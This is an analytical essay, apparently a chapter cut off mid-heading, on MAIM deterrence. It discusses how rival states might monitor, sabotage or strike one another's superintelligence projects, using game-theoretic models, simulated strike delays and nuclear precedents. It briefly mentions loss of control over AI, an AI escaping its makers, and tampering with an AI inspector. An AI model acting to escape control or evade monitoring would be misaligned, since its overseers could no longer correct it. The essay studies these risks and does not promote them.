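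A data centre training a dangerous system may look from above much like one answering customers' questions. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore want rivals to use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections, which would make them less likely to attack an ordinary commercial service by mistake. Because anyone who inspects a company's code could steal it, they suggest giving the job to an AI system that would examine the code and commands on site and report only whether the facility was keeping to its declared limits. They call this idea speculative. Both governments would have to trust the inspecting system, and each might suspect the other of tampering with it. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that reliable observation is harder than Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge.

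Deterrence also assumes that the other side weighs what it could lose. A clear escalation ladder would do little to deter an extremist group with a warehouse of advanced chips, so Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to stop chip smuggling. But AI companies would still have to remain open to attack by foreign states. According to Barnett and Scher, the companies' security must therefore be good enough to keep terrorists from stealing AI systems, but poor enough for rival governments to watch the projects and disrupt them.

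The most contested request is that states should not harden their AI projects in ways that rivals would see as a drastic escalation. A sealed project deep under a mountain would look like a bid for dominance, and rivals would have fewer mild ways of stopping it. The 1972 treaty is only a partial precedent for this request. Under MAD, cities stayed vulnerable, but enough missiles stayed safe, many of them in submarines, that neither side could gain by trying to destroy the other's missiles first. MAIM would keep the AI projects themselves exposed, so striking first would work. Mazarr says that MAIM "inverts the true logic of Cold War MAD".

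Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI progress, while both hide, disperse and harden their facilities and keep the means to retaliate. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also propose deterring conflict by making the AI industry more resilient.

This disagreement stems from different forecasts. Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps and at different times in different fields, so that no single moment would let anyone impose total dominance. A well-protected data centre would then pose little threat to rivals. But if an intelligence recursion could produce a sudden lead, hardening would shield the project that rivals most wanted to stop. Hendrycks and Khoja predict that an opaque, heavily hardened race would bring panic and uncontrolled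 escalation.

### Why not a moratorium or a monopoly?

Hendrycks and colleagues rejected three other strategies. One was a hands-off strategy, which would let AI companies move fast without government restrictions. This conflicts with the aim of keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists. Another was a voluntary moratorium, under which countries would stop AI development immediately or when their systems showed dangerous abilities, such as advanced hacking. But armed forces want those abilities, and each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret if it had no way to check. Hendrycks and Khoja also doubt that wary rivals would accept a voluntary halt unless somebody could detect violations and prevent them from succeeding.

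This is an argument against a moratorium that relies on good faith. But Barnett and Scher want an "Off Switch", the technical and legal machinery to monitor AI development everywhere and stop it on demand, and a halt that used it would not be voluntary in the same sense. The two camps are closer on this point than their labels suggest, since Hendrycks and Khoja describe escalation ladders, transparency and verification as "scaffolding" for enforceable agreements. They think states would have little reason to accept inspections without the pressure of deterrence.

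Hendrycks and colleagues also rejected a bid for monopoly. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI first. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine the result as a compound in the American desert that satellites could see and missiles could reach. Its stated purpose would confirm Beijing's worst suspicions. The plan works only if China does nothing while the United States either comes to dominate it or loses control of the system.

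None of this would require states to give up AI. Hendrycks and colleagues want the United States to compete hard in chips, drones and the use of AI across the economy. They propose avoiding certain kinds of AI development and competing in everything else, so it matters a great deal where the line between the two is and whether anybody can see it.

### A description or a recommendation?

*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that the leading AI powers are already in a state of MAIM, because sabotage is fairly easy and no superpower would accept a large disadvantage. It also recommends that governments maintain this situation and make it safer. The description could be true even if the recommendation were bad advice. If a MAIM regime does not yet exist, a government might still decide to create one.

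MAIM's proponents have not always been consistent about whether it will arise by default or has to be put in place. In TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, the inventors of the term wrote that they expected MAIM to "become the default regime" as nations recognized the possibility. The Center for AI Safety promoted the strategy by saying that policymakers "must put this strategy into action". By September 2025, Hendrycks and Khoja described the default as "unstructured preemption", which MAIM's measures would convert into a more stable form of deterrence.

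That last version is easier to defend. If MAIM already deterred the leading powers, we would expect their governments to hold back for fear of sabotage, but Mazarr saw little sign of such fear. American officials assumed that they were ahead and could stay there, and most reports suggested that Chinese experts saw a gradual competition in which using AI mattered as much as having the best model. The evidence supports the weaker claim that states have the motive and some of the means for sabotage, and might come to deter one another if they began to take superintelligence seriously.

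The restatement also changes what critics have to prove. Rehman and colleagues warned that poor intelligence might lead a state to attack too early. Hendrycks and Khoja agree, but say that any race to superintelligence carries this danger, with or without MAIM. They are right that a critic cannot blame MAIM for every war that AI might cause. But its supporters need to show that publicly announced threats and exposed data centres would work better than Mazarr's combination of pledges and protection, not only better than an unmanaged race.

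### Who would be the aggressor?

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr called the threat to sabotage a rival's project "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this mistakes self-defence for aggression. They argue that a state pursuing total dominance through superintelligence is the one acting unilaterally and coercively, and that others could consider its bid an act of war. They see a rival's threat against the project as an attempt to preserve some balance of power.

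They admit that few people yet see building an AI system as a grave escalation, but they expect opinion to change as governments come to understand the stakes. They note that MAD would have sounded absurd to many people in 1930. For now, though, Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from "engaging in ostensibly harmless activity".

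Hendrycks and Khoja describe MAIM as preemption and compare it to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. A strike on a training run would rarely count as preemption in the stricter sense of the word. But if a bid for dominance is already an act of aggression, as they claim, then disabling it is a response to an attack. Otherwise, the sabotage is a preventive attack like those Kennedy considered against China.

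Part of the disagreement is only about wording, since a threat can be both coercive and justified, as defenders of nuclear deterrence generally believe. The substantive question is whether the finished system would leave rivals at its owner's mercy, which depends on what the owner would do with it.

The self-defence argument is strongest when a government has openly announced that it means to dominate. Real projects are more ambiguous. A company may automate its research simply to make more money, and from abroad this could look the same as a national bid for power. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a state confirms its "belligerent intentions" if it rejects demands for transparency and hardens its project after others have taken intermediate steps against it. But a state might equally harden its data centres to protect them from repeated sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja's principle also applies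 to every state. An American government that adopted it would accept that China could justifiably sabotage an American project, a position it might struggle to defend in Congress.

### Sabotage as one possible world order

Barnett and Scher treat threats of sabotage as one of four ways the world could respond to advanced AI, and they rate the risks of each. In the first, countries build an Off Switch and eventually use it to halt AI development. In the second, the United States runs a national project to gain control over AI development worldwide. In "Light-Touch", private companies carry on with little government interference. In "Threat of Sabotage", AI advances slowly because states disrupt one another's projects or hold back for fear of disruption.

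| Regime | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Harmful lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| Threat of Sabotage | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

These ratings are the judgements of Barnett and Scher, who openly prefer the first option and say they are very uncertain how likely or stable a sabotage regime would be. They rate the risks of losing control and of harmful lock-in as lower under threats of sabotage than in a race led by the US government, but the risk of war as still high.

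The danger of losing control remains because fear of a rival is only one reason to hurry. Barnett and Scher suggest that even if the United States and China convinced each other that neither would seek a decisive advantage, companies in both might still rush towards superintelligence for profit. *Against racing to AGI* raises a different worry, that countries in a long standoff would want AI systems built to beat an adversary, and that such systems might develop a dangerous tendency to seek power. But a standoff could also give researchers more years to learn how to control AI. The paper leaves open whether a standoff would raise or lower the risk of losing control overall, and whether states should pursue deterrence at all.

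According to Barnett and Scher, stability depends on whether rivals can notice and respond to a secret AI project within the breakout time, which is how long a country would need to advance secretly beyond the permitted level of AI. If rivals need four months to discover a hidden project and two more to disable it, a breakout time of a year leaves a margin of six months, while one of five months is too short. The margin could also shrink because the target may learn from each act of sabotage how to block that method in future.

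Governments could widen the margin by permitting monitoring, which would let them notice a breakout sooner, and by dismantling data centres and chip factories, which would make a breakout take longer. Earlier treaties used similar measures. The Treaty on Open Skies let countries fly reconnaissance planes over one another's territory, and the naval powers scrapped warships under the Washington treaty of 1922. Destroying hardware might not be enough once AI systems can automate AI research, because a country that kept such a system might break out quickly even with few chips. Barnett and Scher suggest that states might then have to delete their most capable systems and go back to weaker ones, though they acknowledge that it would be difficult to verify that nobody had kept a copy.

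## Could a state see the danger in time and stop it?

A rival can stop a bid for dominance only if it notices the project early enough and can disable it for long enough to matter. But its spies may misjudge what a company is training, and a company that loses a data centre still has its engineers, its designs and perhaps a copy of its best model.

### Drawing the line

David Abecassis tested MAIM against seven conditions in *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Barnett and Scher work. A red line must be impossible to bypass, visible to rivals and clear to both sides. The threatening state must be able and willing to act. The target must care about losses, and the threatened loss must outweigh what it would gain by crossing the line. Abecassis thinks MAIM's main defect is the lack of a usable red line.

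A missile launch is a single event, but AI companies automate their research gradually. If AI does 20 per cent of a company's research in January and takes over another five percentage points every month, it will do all of it sixteen months later, without any one month looking like a turning point. A rival that tolerated 60 per cent would find it hard to justify bombing the company at 65. Abecassis calls this "salami slicing", as do Wildeford and Delaney, a term from older disputes about deterring an aggressor that advances in small steps.

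Hendrycks and Khoja defend an imprecise line by comparing it to the law, much of which relies on words like "reasonable" that judges interpret case by case. They consider tax law, which mostly avoids such words, unusually fragile. They expect the two governments to clarify in continuing talks what counts as full automation of AI research. But the comparison overlooks that a judge decides what was reasonable after hearing the evidence, whereas a foreign government would have to decide whether research was "fully" automated from whatever its spies had collected.

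MIRI's essay explains why it is difficult to draw the line earlier, at the point where a company trains a system capable of automating research. AI abilities tend to improve together, so a company that trains a better programming assistant probably also gets a better automated researcher. A ban on automated researchers would therefore cover programming assistants, which are the sort of commercial product that Hendrycks and colleagues want states to keep developing. Developers can't predict precisely what a new model will be able to do. They can also keep improving it after the main training run, by training it further or by giving it *scaffolding*, software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks. An inspector could test a model thoroughly on the day its training finished and still miss what it could do three months later.

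Another objection, from Abecassis, is that a rival that waits for full automation is reacting as late as it can, and an intelligence recursion might be over before anyone could identify it and respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months or years, which they consider plenty. But the short end of that range may be less time than a rival needs to discover a hidden recursion and disable it. Hendrycks and Khoja add that if a recursion turns out to be too close to superintelligence, monitoring would let states agree on earlier red lines.

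That answer depends on monitoring. Under MAIM, the threat of sabotage is supposed to persuade rivals to accept inspections. MIRI's essay calls this circular, because a state can't credibly threaten to punish something it needs inspections to see. Abecassis thinks a state could avoid this problem only by threatening things with no clear connection to dangerous AI, which would look a lot like blackmail. Hendrycks and Khoja instead expect deterrence to begin with what spies and hackers can do unaided and to develop into a system of inspections later, so their plan needs ordinary espionage to work fairly well from the start.

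Abecassis would rather draw the red line at things that are hard to hide, such as making advanced chips or concentrating them in large data centres. Observers could detect violations much more easily, but the line would also forbid a lot of harmless activity, because the same chips are used in medicine and ordinary business. Abecassis accepts that this would delay some of AI's benefits.

### What can outsiders see?

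Foreign agencies can count chips, follow construction from satellites and estimate a site's electricity use. Jason Ross Arnold warns in AI Frontiers, a magazine that Hendrycks edits, that these may be poor measures of progress. Better algorithms, new model designs and more efficient use of data can matter as much as hardware, and they leave almost no outward trace. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model it had built with much less money and infrastructure than comparable American systems. Senior officials from the Biden and Trump administrations said it surprised them.

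Hardware can also lead a state to overestimate a rival's progress. In one of Arnold's examples, American analysts see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it is racing ahead, when it is preparing a national cloud computing service. The United States then sabotages a harmless project. In another example, American spies miss a powerful new model design, and China reaches superintelligence first.

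Watching the United States means tracking at least a dozen laboratories that work on frontier AI, some at several sites, but Arnold describes security at even the biggest as shockingly lax. Chinese companies are probably much harder to infiltrate, though many of them publish their models, so outsiders can learn a good deal about what those models can do. Either government might also spread false information to make its progress look slower. A spy inside a laboratory to check on its progress can also steal its methods, so the laboratory has good reason to treat monitoring as theft.

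Hendrycks and Khoja reply, as they did to Rehman and colleagues, that the danger comes from the race for superintelligence, not from MAIM. They also see promise in early work on verifying where chips are and on using AI to help inspect data centres. Arnold worries that such tools may not exist until after the critical thresholds have been crossed.

Even if the race is to blame, some policies depend more than others on knowing what a rival is training. A government that relies on sabotage needs that knowledge to decide when to act, while Mazarr's combination of pledges and protection works about equally well without it.

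METR's assessment of Anthropic in November 2026 showed how much an outsider can miss. According to Mowshowitz, anyone who looked only at the company's public models could have argued that progress had jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old pace. The unreleased models made that argument untenable. METR had access to their test scores and training figures, as well as to internal forecasts, and it interviewed staff. METR's own team had not expected a substantial speed-up.

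Even this degree of access left a lot unsettled. METR reported that much of the evidence Anthropic had redacted had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that its models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But even after almost four months, the evaluators could not be sure whether those models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold, and they thought it plausible that they had.

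Outsiders have had to take more on trust. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026), writing for Anthropic on 4 December, refused to give a British House of Commons committee the unredacted report. White said the redacted information was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers, but accepted that withholding it "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". In a reply under the same title, the committee's chair, Byrne (2026), asked for a confidential copy by 11 December.

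A hostile intelligence service would steal information rather than request it. If security at American companies is as poor as Arnold, Hendrycks and Khoja believe, Beijing may know more about Anthropic's research than Parliament does. But it would have to interpret stolen fragments without being able to question the staff, and METR found the evidence ambiguous even though it could question them.

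### Mistaken attacks and missed ones

In Fearon's and Powell's explanations of preventive war, one state is growing stronger and both sides can see it. Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, observe that most large and rapid shifts of power happen because a state decides to invest in arms. They argue that if rivals can see that decision perfectly, the threat of preventive war deters the investment and peace holds. If the investment might go unnoticed, the state may be tempted to complete it in secret and present its rivals with a fait accompli. Knowing this, its rivals may attack without conclusive evidence that it is arming.

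A game much simpler than the original model shows how this produces both kinds of mistake. The leader secretly decides whether to start a dangerous project. If it does, its rival finds proof with probability q and then always attacks. If the rival finds nothing, it has to guess, because an innocent leader leaves no proof either. If the project succeeds, the leader gains 40 and the rival loses 100. An attack always works, but the rival loses 20 by attacking. The leader loses 40 if the attack destroys a real project and 30 if the leader was innocent.

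A rival that has found nothing does better by attacking if it thinks the chance of a hidden project is above one in five, because its expected loss from waiting is then greater than the 20 it loses by attacking. If the rival never attacks without proof, the leader's expected payoff from starting a project is 40(1 − q) − 40q, where q is the chance that the rival detects it. This payoff is negative whenever q is above one half, so the leader has no reason to start. Good intelligence therefore prevents both the project and the attack, as in Debs and Monteiro's transparent case.

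If q is lower, no fixed plan is stable. A leader that knows its rival will wait for proof starts a project. But if the leader always started one, the rival would always attack, and the leader would be better off not starting one. The only equilibrium, in which neither side can predict what the other will do, has the following results.

| Chance of finding proof (q) | Leader starts a project | Rival attacks an innocent leader | Project succeeds unnoticed |
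|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 64% | 4% |
| 20% | 24% | 54% | 6% |
| 40% | 29% | 31% | 10% |
| 60% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Mistaken attacks are far more common than missed projects here because a missed project is five times as bad for the rival as launching an attack. Better spying makes mistaken attacks rarer, but it makes missed projects more common until q passes one half, because a rival with better spies is more willing to believe them when they find nothing.

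How much the rival loses by attacking also matters. If it loses only 10, it needs to be just over 10 per cent sure of a hidden project before it strikes. With q at 20 per cent, the chance that it attacks an innocent leader rises from 54 to 62 per cent. This is a drawback of preparing more cyberattacks as alternatives to missiles, as Hendrycks and colleagues recommend. A mistaken cyberattack does much less harm than a mistaken missile strike, but governments will probably attack by mistake more often if they have less to lose by attacking and observation does not improve.

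Real governments don't choose at random, and the percentages depend on invented payoffs, but the same basic problem arose in Iraq. The United States invaded in 2003 largely over weapons programmes that turned out not to exist, after inspectors and spies had failed for years to prove that the programmes had ended.

### How long would sabotage last?

Suppose the rival guesses correctly and acts. How much time it gains depends on what it damages and what the leader can restore.

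Covert interference with a training run may gain the attacker very little. Developers track a model's performance closely during training, as MIRI's essay explains, and if something goes wrong they can return to an earlier saved version. If engineers notice a problem after ten days and have a clean copy from the day before it began, they lose about eleven days of work plus the time needed to find the cause. Damage that nobody notices could set them back much further. The attacker could perhaps repeat the sabotage, but each attempt gives the engineers another chance to learn how it works.

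Abecassis reports that in two tabletop exercises about a race to superintelligence, players on the American and Chinese sides commonly sabotaged each other in secret. Both projects slowed but continued. Abecassis admits that the sample is limited, but has yet to see a game in which spying, cyberattacks or even missile strikes halted AI development.

A cyberattack meant to destroy equipment is unlikely to reach all of a large project, because the work may be spread over several sites with different hardware and operators. Once staff see machines failing, they can turn off the power and save the rest. The attack would probably slow the project rather than stop it.

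Missiles can destroy buildings, as strikes on data centres in the Gulf have shown, but they can't destroy what a company knows. A finished model is a set of files that its owner can copy to several places. The engineers know the methods used to build it, and some of those methods may be in published papers. Losing a data centre would still hurt, because the owner would need many chips to run the model on a large scale, but the owner could carry on from its best existing system. Wildeford and Delaney add that the owner could move training elsewhere, rebuild, or put important facilities underground.

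Heat makes the largest sites hard to bury, which may discourage a company trying to keep its costs down. A government that expected an attack might accept a slower and more expensive site, or connect many smaller ones.

A simulation of strikes on American and Chinese computing hardware gives a rough idea of how long they would delay AI development. It starts from the amount of computing each country would need to reach superintelligence or an earlier milestone, such as AI that matches the best human AI researchers. It assumes that hardware keeps growing as forecast and that more hardware also speeds up software improvements, because researchers can run more experiments. In the simulation, China's share of the world's AI computing falls from about 14 per cent to about 9 per cent by the time of the strike, as the United States closes off China's imports, smuggling routes and rented capacity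 abroad. The simulation then removes part of one country's hardware and calculates how much later that country reaches the milestone.

Strikes on data centres alone gain little time, even if they destroy 90 per cent of a country's computing. If a country's stock of chips triples every year, a stock of 1 today becomes 3 in twelve months, and two of those three units don't exist yet. An attacker that destroys 0.9 today still leaves the country with 2.1 at the end of the year, and the country reaches 3 about three months late.

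Chip factories are better targets than data centres, because only a handful of them make the most advanced chips. In the simulation, destroying the main factories in Taiwan and China causes a delay almost ten times as long at its peak. But this works best early, when few people have seen evidence that would justify an attack. By the time such evidence exists, the leader has already installed most of the chips it needs. The attacker can also combine both kinds of strike, or repeatedly destroy new data centres as they open. Repeated strikes are the most effective approach and the closest to open war.

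The simulated delays are roughly one to five years, but none is longer than three years if the attack comes in the last year before superintelligence. To achieve even these delays, the attacker would have to hit several dozen targets in the territory of a nuclear power. This is harder for China than for the United States, since China would have to destroy more sites and is less able to strike at long range.

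The government under attack could also pool most of its country's remaining AI computing in the leading project. Suppose the leading company has a quarter of the country's AI computing, and an attack destroys half of the country's total. If the government then gives the company nine-tenths of what is left, the company has 45 per cent of the original total, nearly twice as much as before the attack. In the simulation, this kind of pooling cancels out much of the delay, and a light attack can even speed up the leading project.

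These estimates assume that the country keeps building at its planned pace, but private investors might refuse to pay for data centres that a foreign power had promised to destroy. The delay would then be longer unless the government replaced their money. The simulation also covers only computing hardware, so it leaves out attacks on power stations and researchers.

The value of a one- or two-year delay depends on which danger the rival fears. If it fears domination by a leader six months ahead, an eighteen-month delay would more than erase the lead, at least if the rival's own project escaped retaliation. Theft could have a similar effect without slowing anyone down. Wildeford and Delaney thought in April 2025 that China could very probably steal an American model if it wanted to, and a reader commenting on their article counted this as sabotage because it narrows the gap. But if the rival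 fears that the leader will lose control of its system, theft makes matters worse, since two countries would then have the dangerous model. In that case, a delay would help only if somebody used the time to make the system safer or negotiate a halt.

### What attacks on nuclear programmes achieved

Attacks on nuclear programmes have had similarly mixed results. On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a reactor that France had sold to Iraq, before it began operating. This closed off Iraq's most obvious route to plutonium. But according to the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), Iraq had no nuclear weapons programme at the time, and the raid caused it to start one in secret. The new programme took a slower and more difficult technical route, yet by 1991 Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb. Defeat in the Gulf War and the inspections that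 followed ended the programme.

The raid may have prevented an earlier bomb, though it is hard to know what Iraq would have done with the reactor. Still, it persuaded the Iraqi government to try harder and to hide its work. An AI company could respond in the same way more quickly, because it would not need a new technical route and could run the same training methods in places that were harder to find.

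The Stuxnet worm did only limited damage at Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz, affecting about 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have reached, according to an estimate given in MIRI's essay. David Sanger of the *New York Times* wrote in 2012 that Obama administration officials believed the operation had set Iran back eighteen months to two years, but that some experts doubted this because enrichment had steadily recovered. Stuxnet depended on surprise, and Iran was on its guard after 2010.

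The American and Israeli strikes of June 2025 used far more force. American bombers hit three sites, including Fordow, an enrichment plant deep inside a mountain. In an early assessment, the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency estimated that the strikes had delayed Iran's nuclear programme by a few months. About ten days after the American bombing, the Pentagon put the delay at up to two years. Inspectors could no longer confirm the location of about 440 kilograms of uranium that Iran had enriched to 60 per cent, most of the way to weapons grade.

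The missing uranium is a useful comparison for AI. It had taken a huge plant years to produce, but it was compact enough to move, and anyone who had it could skip most of the work. Model weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine how a model behaves, are far easier to move than uranium and very easy to copy. The attacker could photograph a ruined data centre from space and still not know whether the leader had lost its best system.

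AI might favour the attacker in one respect. A two-year delay was short compared with the decades Iran spent on its programme, but in an intelligence explosion the same delay could outlast the whole contest.

### Cutting off the chips

Governments can also deny a rival computing power without breaking anything. The United States has restricted China's access to advanced chips since October 2022. Chinese companies got round the restrictions partly by renting time on chips in other countries, which didn't require shipping hardware to China. In November 2026 the US government issued a rule to prevent this, according to BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that runs export controls.

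The rule took effect on 19 November. As Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains, companies now need a licence to supply advanced chips anywhere in the world if they know a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing to firms headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of *total processing performance*, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. About 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a 2022 design, would reach it, whereas the largest AI training clusters contain more than 100,000 chips. The rule counts connected data centres together, so operators can't avoid the limit by dividing the work among them.

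Data centres that already sold this much computing to Chinese firms have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, where officials feared buyers would pass them on to China. American companies operating in those countries are largely exempt.

The rule is too new for anyone to measure its effect on Chinese companies. Losing access to rented chips should slow them down, but DeepSeek built R1 with relatively little hardware, so better methods may make up for part of the loss.

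Chip controls fit the simulation's finding that restricting future supply is more worthwhile than destroying existing hardware. They are also easy to attribute and reverse, so a government can bargain with them, which it can't do with secret sabotage. But they take years to have their full effect. A government that introduced them after discovering a recursion would be too late, because the leader would already have its chips.

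They also currently work in the wrong direction for MAIM, which requires the trailing state to be able to hold back the leader. Here the leader is restricting the trailing state. China could try to respond by restricting the minerals that chip makers need, although the United States and its allies could probably replace these more easily than China can replace advanced chips. It could do much greater damage by blockading or attacking Taiwan, where most of the best chips are made, but that would also cut off many of the chips that reach China's own AI companies, including smuggled ones.

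### Who gains from AI that finds software flaws?

AI systems have become very good at finding exploitable flaws in software. This initially seems to help the saboteur, because the defender has to block every way in and the saboteur needs only one. Some of the most important targets are also slow to repair. A company can update its own programs in hours, but it may have to wait for an outside supplier to fix its cooling-control software, and then for a convenient time to shut the equipment down.

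The leader has advantages too, however. It can examine all its own code, much of which the attacker has never seen. It also has the best AI and can use it to repair its systems, possibly months before a rival has a comparable tool. If AI skill decides the contest between hackers and defenders, the leader's project will become harder to hack as rivals grow more afraid of it. Insiders would still be a danger, because fixing code doesn't stop employees from misusing legitimate access.

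Nobody knows which of these effects will be stronger. Wildeford and Delaney acknowledge that advances in either attack or defence could change how easy it is to steal a model. According to MIRI's essay, developers have been unable to forecast how good their next model will be at finding flaws. A rival therefore can't be confident that a method of sabotage that would work today will still work in six months. A cyber unit might spend years gaining secret access to the leader's data centres and lose it in a single round of AI-assisted repairs, so its government has a reason to use that access while it still can.

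## Would a nuclear-armed state strike another's AI project?

The United States and China are the two countries best able to sabotage each other's AI projects, and both have nuclear weapons. Iraq and Syria had none when Israel bombed their reactors in 1981 and 2007. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) judged the probability that the AI race would lead to preventive war to be low in absolute terms. Hendrycks and colleagues, by contrast, expect rivals to attack unless an organised system of deterrence restrains them.

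Burdette and Demelash, who work at RAND, later revised the paper as *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*. The first version was about preventive war. The revision covers preventive attacks more broadly, but its low estimate is still for war. An attack that ruins a training run or damages a power station may never lead to war, so someone who accepts the estimate could still expect a good deal of sabotage.

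### What would push a government to attack

In the revised framework, which the newsletter Import AI quotes, the pressure to attack depends on four variables. One is the kind of shift in power leaders expect. They have most reason for alarm if they expect AI to bring explosive economic growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also think the change will be fast and the first country will stay ahead.

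Experts disagree about whether AI will produce a shift like that. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) is a collection of essays from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania. In one essay, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe expect the major powers to reach important milestones at nearly the same time. They think a state that did pull ahead would have little reason to do anything drastic, because it would be unsure how far ahead it was or how long its lead would last. In another, Sarah Kreps describes this kind of uncertainty as the main danger, because governments that cannot tell how far a rival has got are likely to miscalculate.

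The decision to strike would also depend on how well the available methods of attack would work. Cyberattacks and missiles would probably delay a large project without ending it, so the attacker would need a use for the extra time. Karl Mueller of RAND, also writing in the collection, considers the American AI industry hard to attack effectively because it is so big and varied.

Leaders also have to consider the risk of retaliation, and Mueller points out that sabotage could damage research a trailing state hopes to copy. China might prefer to let American companies do the expensive pioneering work, then steal the results and put them to use faster than the Americans can. Chinese leaders might also doubt that Washington could control an AI system built by a private American company, which would give them less reason to fear it.

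The last factor is whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable, either through open war or through excessive demands that the rival has become too strong to refuse. A government that expects to fight anyway gives up less by fighting early. Relations between Washington and Beijing are tense, but they could improve. Mueller notes that many people who predict breathtaking technological change also assume that the current hostility between the two countries will last, although both will have new leaders in the foreseeable future.

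Burdette and Demelash think an attack is most likely when several of these conditions coincide. A state has to expect a large shift in power that will leave it exposed to a hostile rival, and believe that using force to prevent its decline is worth the sacrifices. This helps explain their low estimate. If each of the four variables had an independent, even chance of favouring an attack, all four would do so only one time in sixteen. But they are probably not independent. A president who becomes convinced that an intelligence explosion has begun in a rival's laboratory will expect a larger shift, accept greater sacrifices, and more readily believe that the rival means harm.

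Burdette and Demelash also found that states are more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. One plausible reason is that a state that already has AGI knows what the technology can do, whereas a trailing state has to act on a forecast. Another is that the leader may be able to use its AI to make sabotage more effective and harder to trace. If they are right that the leader is the more likely attacker, this complicates the case for MAIM, which relies on trailing states to restrain the leader by threatening to attack.

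Both the estimate and Mueller's essay date from 2025. Mueller did not expect AGI before the 2030s, and assumed that armies and economies would need several years after that to absorb it. METR's finding in November 2026 that AI was already speeding up AI research makes it less safe to assume a slow transition. The low estimate may depend on that assumption, though the framework doesn't.

### Could AI overcome a nuclear arsenal?

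In another essay in the collection, James Fearon argues that AI is unlikely to shift power between nuclear states as much as the alarming forecasts suggest. His earlier work explained preventive war by a rising state's inability to make credible promises.

Before nuclear weapons, a state generally could not destroy an enemy's cities until it had defeated the enemy's army. A nuclear state can destroy them even while it is losing on the battlefield. Fearon's example is North Korea, whose population is 7 per cent of America's and 2 per cent of China's. In an earlier age it would have been almost helpless against either without a strong ally. With nuclear weapons it is fairly safe from invasion, and the United States has not been able to make it give them up, despite having a far larger arsenal and economy. Fearon concludes that even enormous economic growth from AI would not let a country conquer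 a nuclear-armed opponent.

AI would change this only if it made possible either a first strike that destroyed all of an opponent's nuclear weapons or a nearly perfect defence against them. A disarming strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, aircraft and hidden stockpiles at almost the same moment. Thousands of pieces of equipment would have to work as intended in an operation nobody could rehearse.

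A simple calculation shows how demanding that is. Suppose the opponent has 300 weapons and the attacker has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each one, independently. The chance of destroying all 300 is only about 5 per cent, and on average three will survive. If the chance for each weapon is 99.9 per cent, there is still about a one-in-four risk that at least one survives. The attacker would also need to know that the true figure was 99.9 per cent and not 99. Fearon doubts that even a superintelligence could reliably estimate the odds for an event that has never happened and that nobody can test.

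Hackers might disable the opponent's command network instead. This would probably work only for a while, so the attacker would then have to bomb the opponent or overthrow its government. States can also defend against this by separating their command systems more strictly from outside networks and giving commanders printed tables of random codes.

Missile defence has similar problems, because an opponent can add decoys and missiles that change course unpredictably. A state that no longer trusted its missiles could smuggle small nuclear devices into the other country or hide them on the seabed. Russia has been developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a very long range, apparently in part because it worries about American missile defence.

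In the bargaining model, all this would raise u, the share the losing side can expect to keep. A nuclear state that lost the AI race could still refuse demands that threatened its survival, so it would have less reason to risk a war to prevent the loss.

Fearon makes an important exception for AI that could brainwash or blackmail a country's leaders and missile officers. The usual countermeasures would fail against it, and he offers no others. But he calls control over the minds of a whole population fanciful, and objects to arguments that assume a future AI could do anything the laws of physics allow. On that assumption, no policy could protect anyone, and the only rational response would be to destroy AI research everywhere at once. Racing to build such a system would make no sense, since nobody could trust their own government with it.

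Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat can be likely even if it is hard to imagine, as viruses were before modern medicine. They also cite a comparison with gorillas trying to work out how humans might defeat them. The point is fair, but it doesn't show how likely a disarming strike is, and Fearon's obstacles would remain even for a very intelligent attacker. For example, the attacker could not work out in advance which of two sealed orders a submarine captain will open if the captain decides by tossing a coin.

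Time is a more serious weakness in Fearon's argument. New submarines and delivery systems take years to build, and Fearon acknowledges, when discussing conventional missiles, that it helps if the defender has time to adjust. An intelligence explosion might not give the defender that time, although the attacker would also have to manufacture new weapons and train people to use them.

Fearon's argument also covers only some of what a rival might fear. Nuclear weapons discourage invasion, but they can't give a country a say in how an AI sovereign divides up resources in space. They also wouldn't help much against a system that had escaped its makers, a subject on which Fearon says he has no considered view. A government that was sure its arsenal would survive might therefore still want to stop the leader's project.

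### Leaders who believe in a decisive advantage

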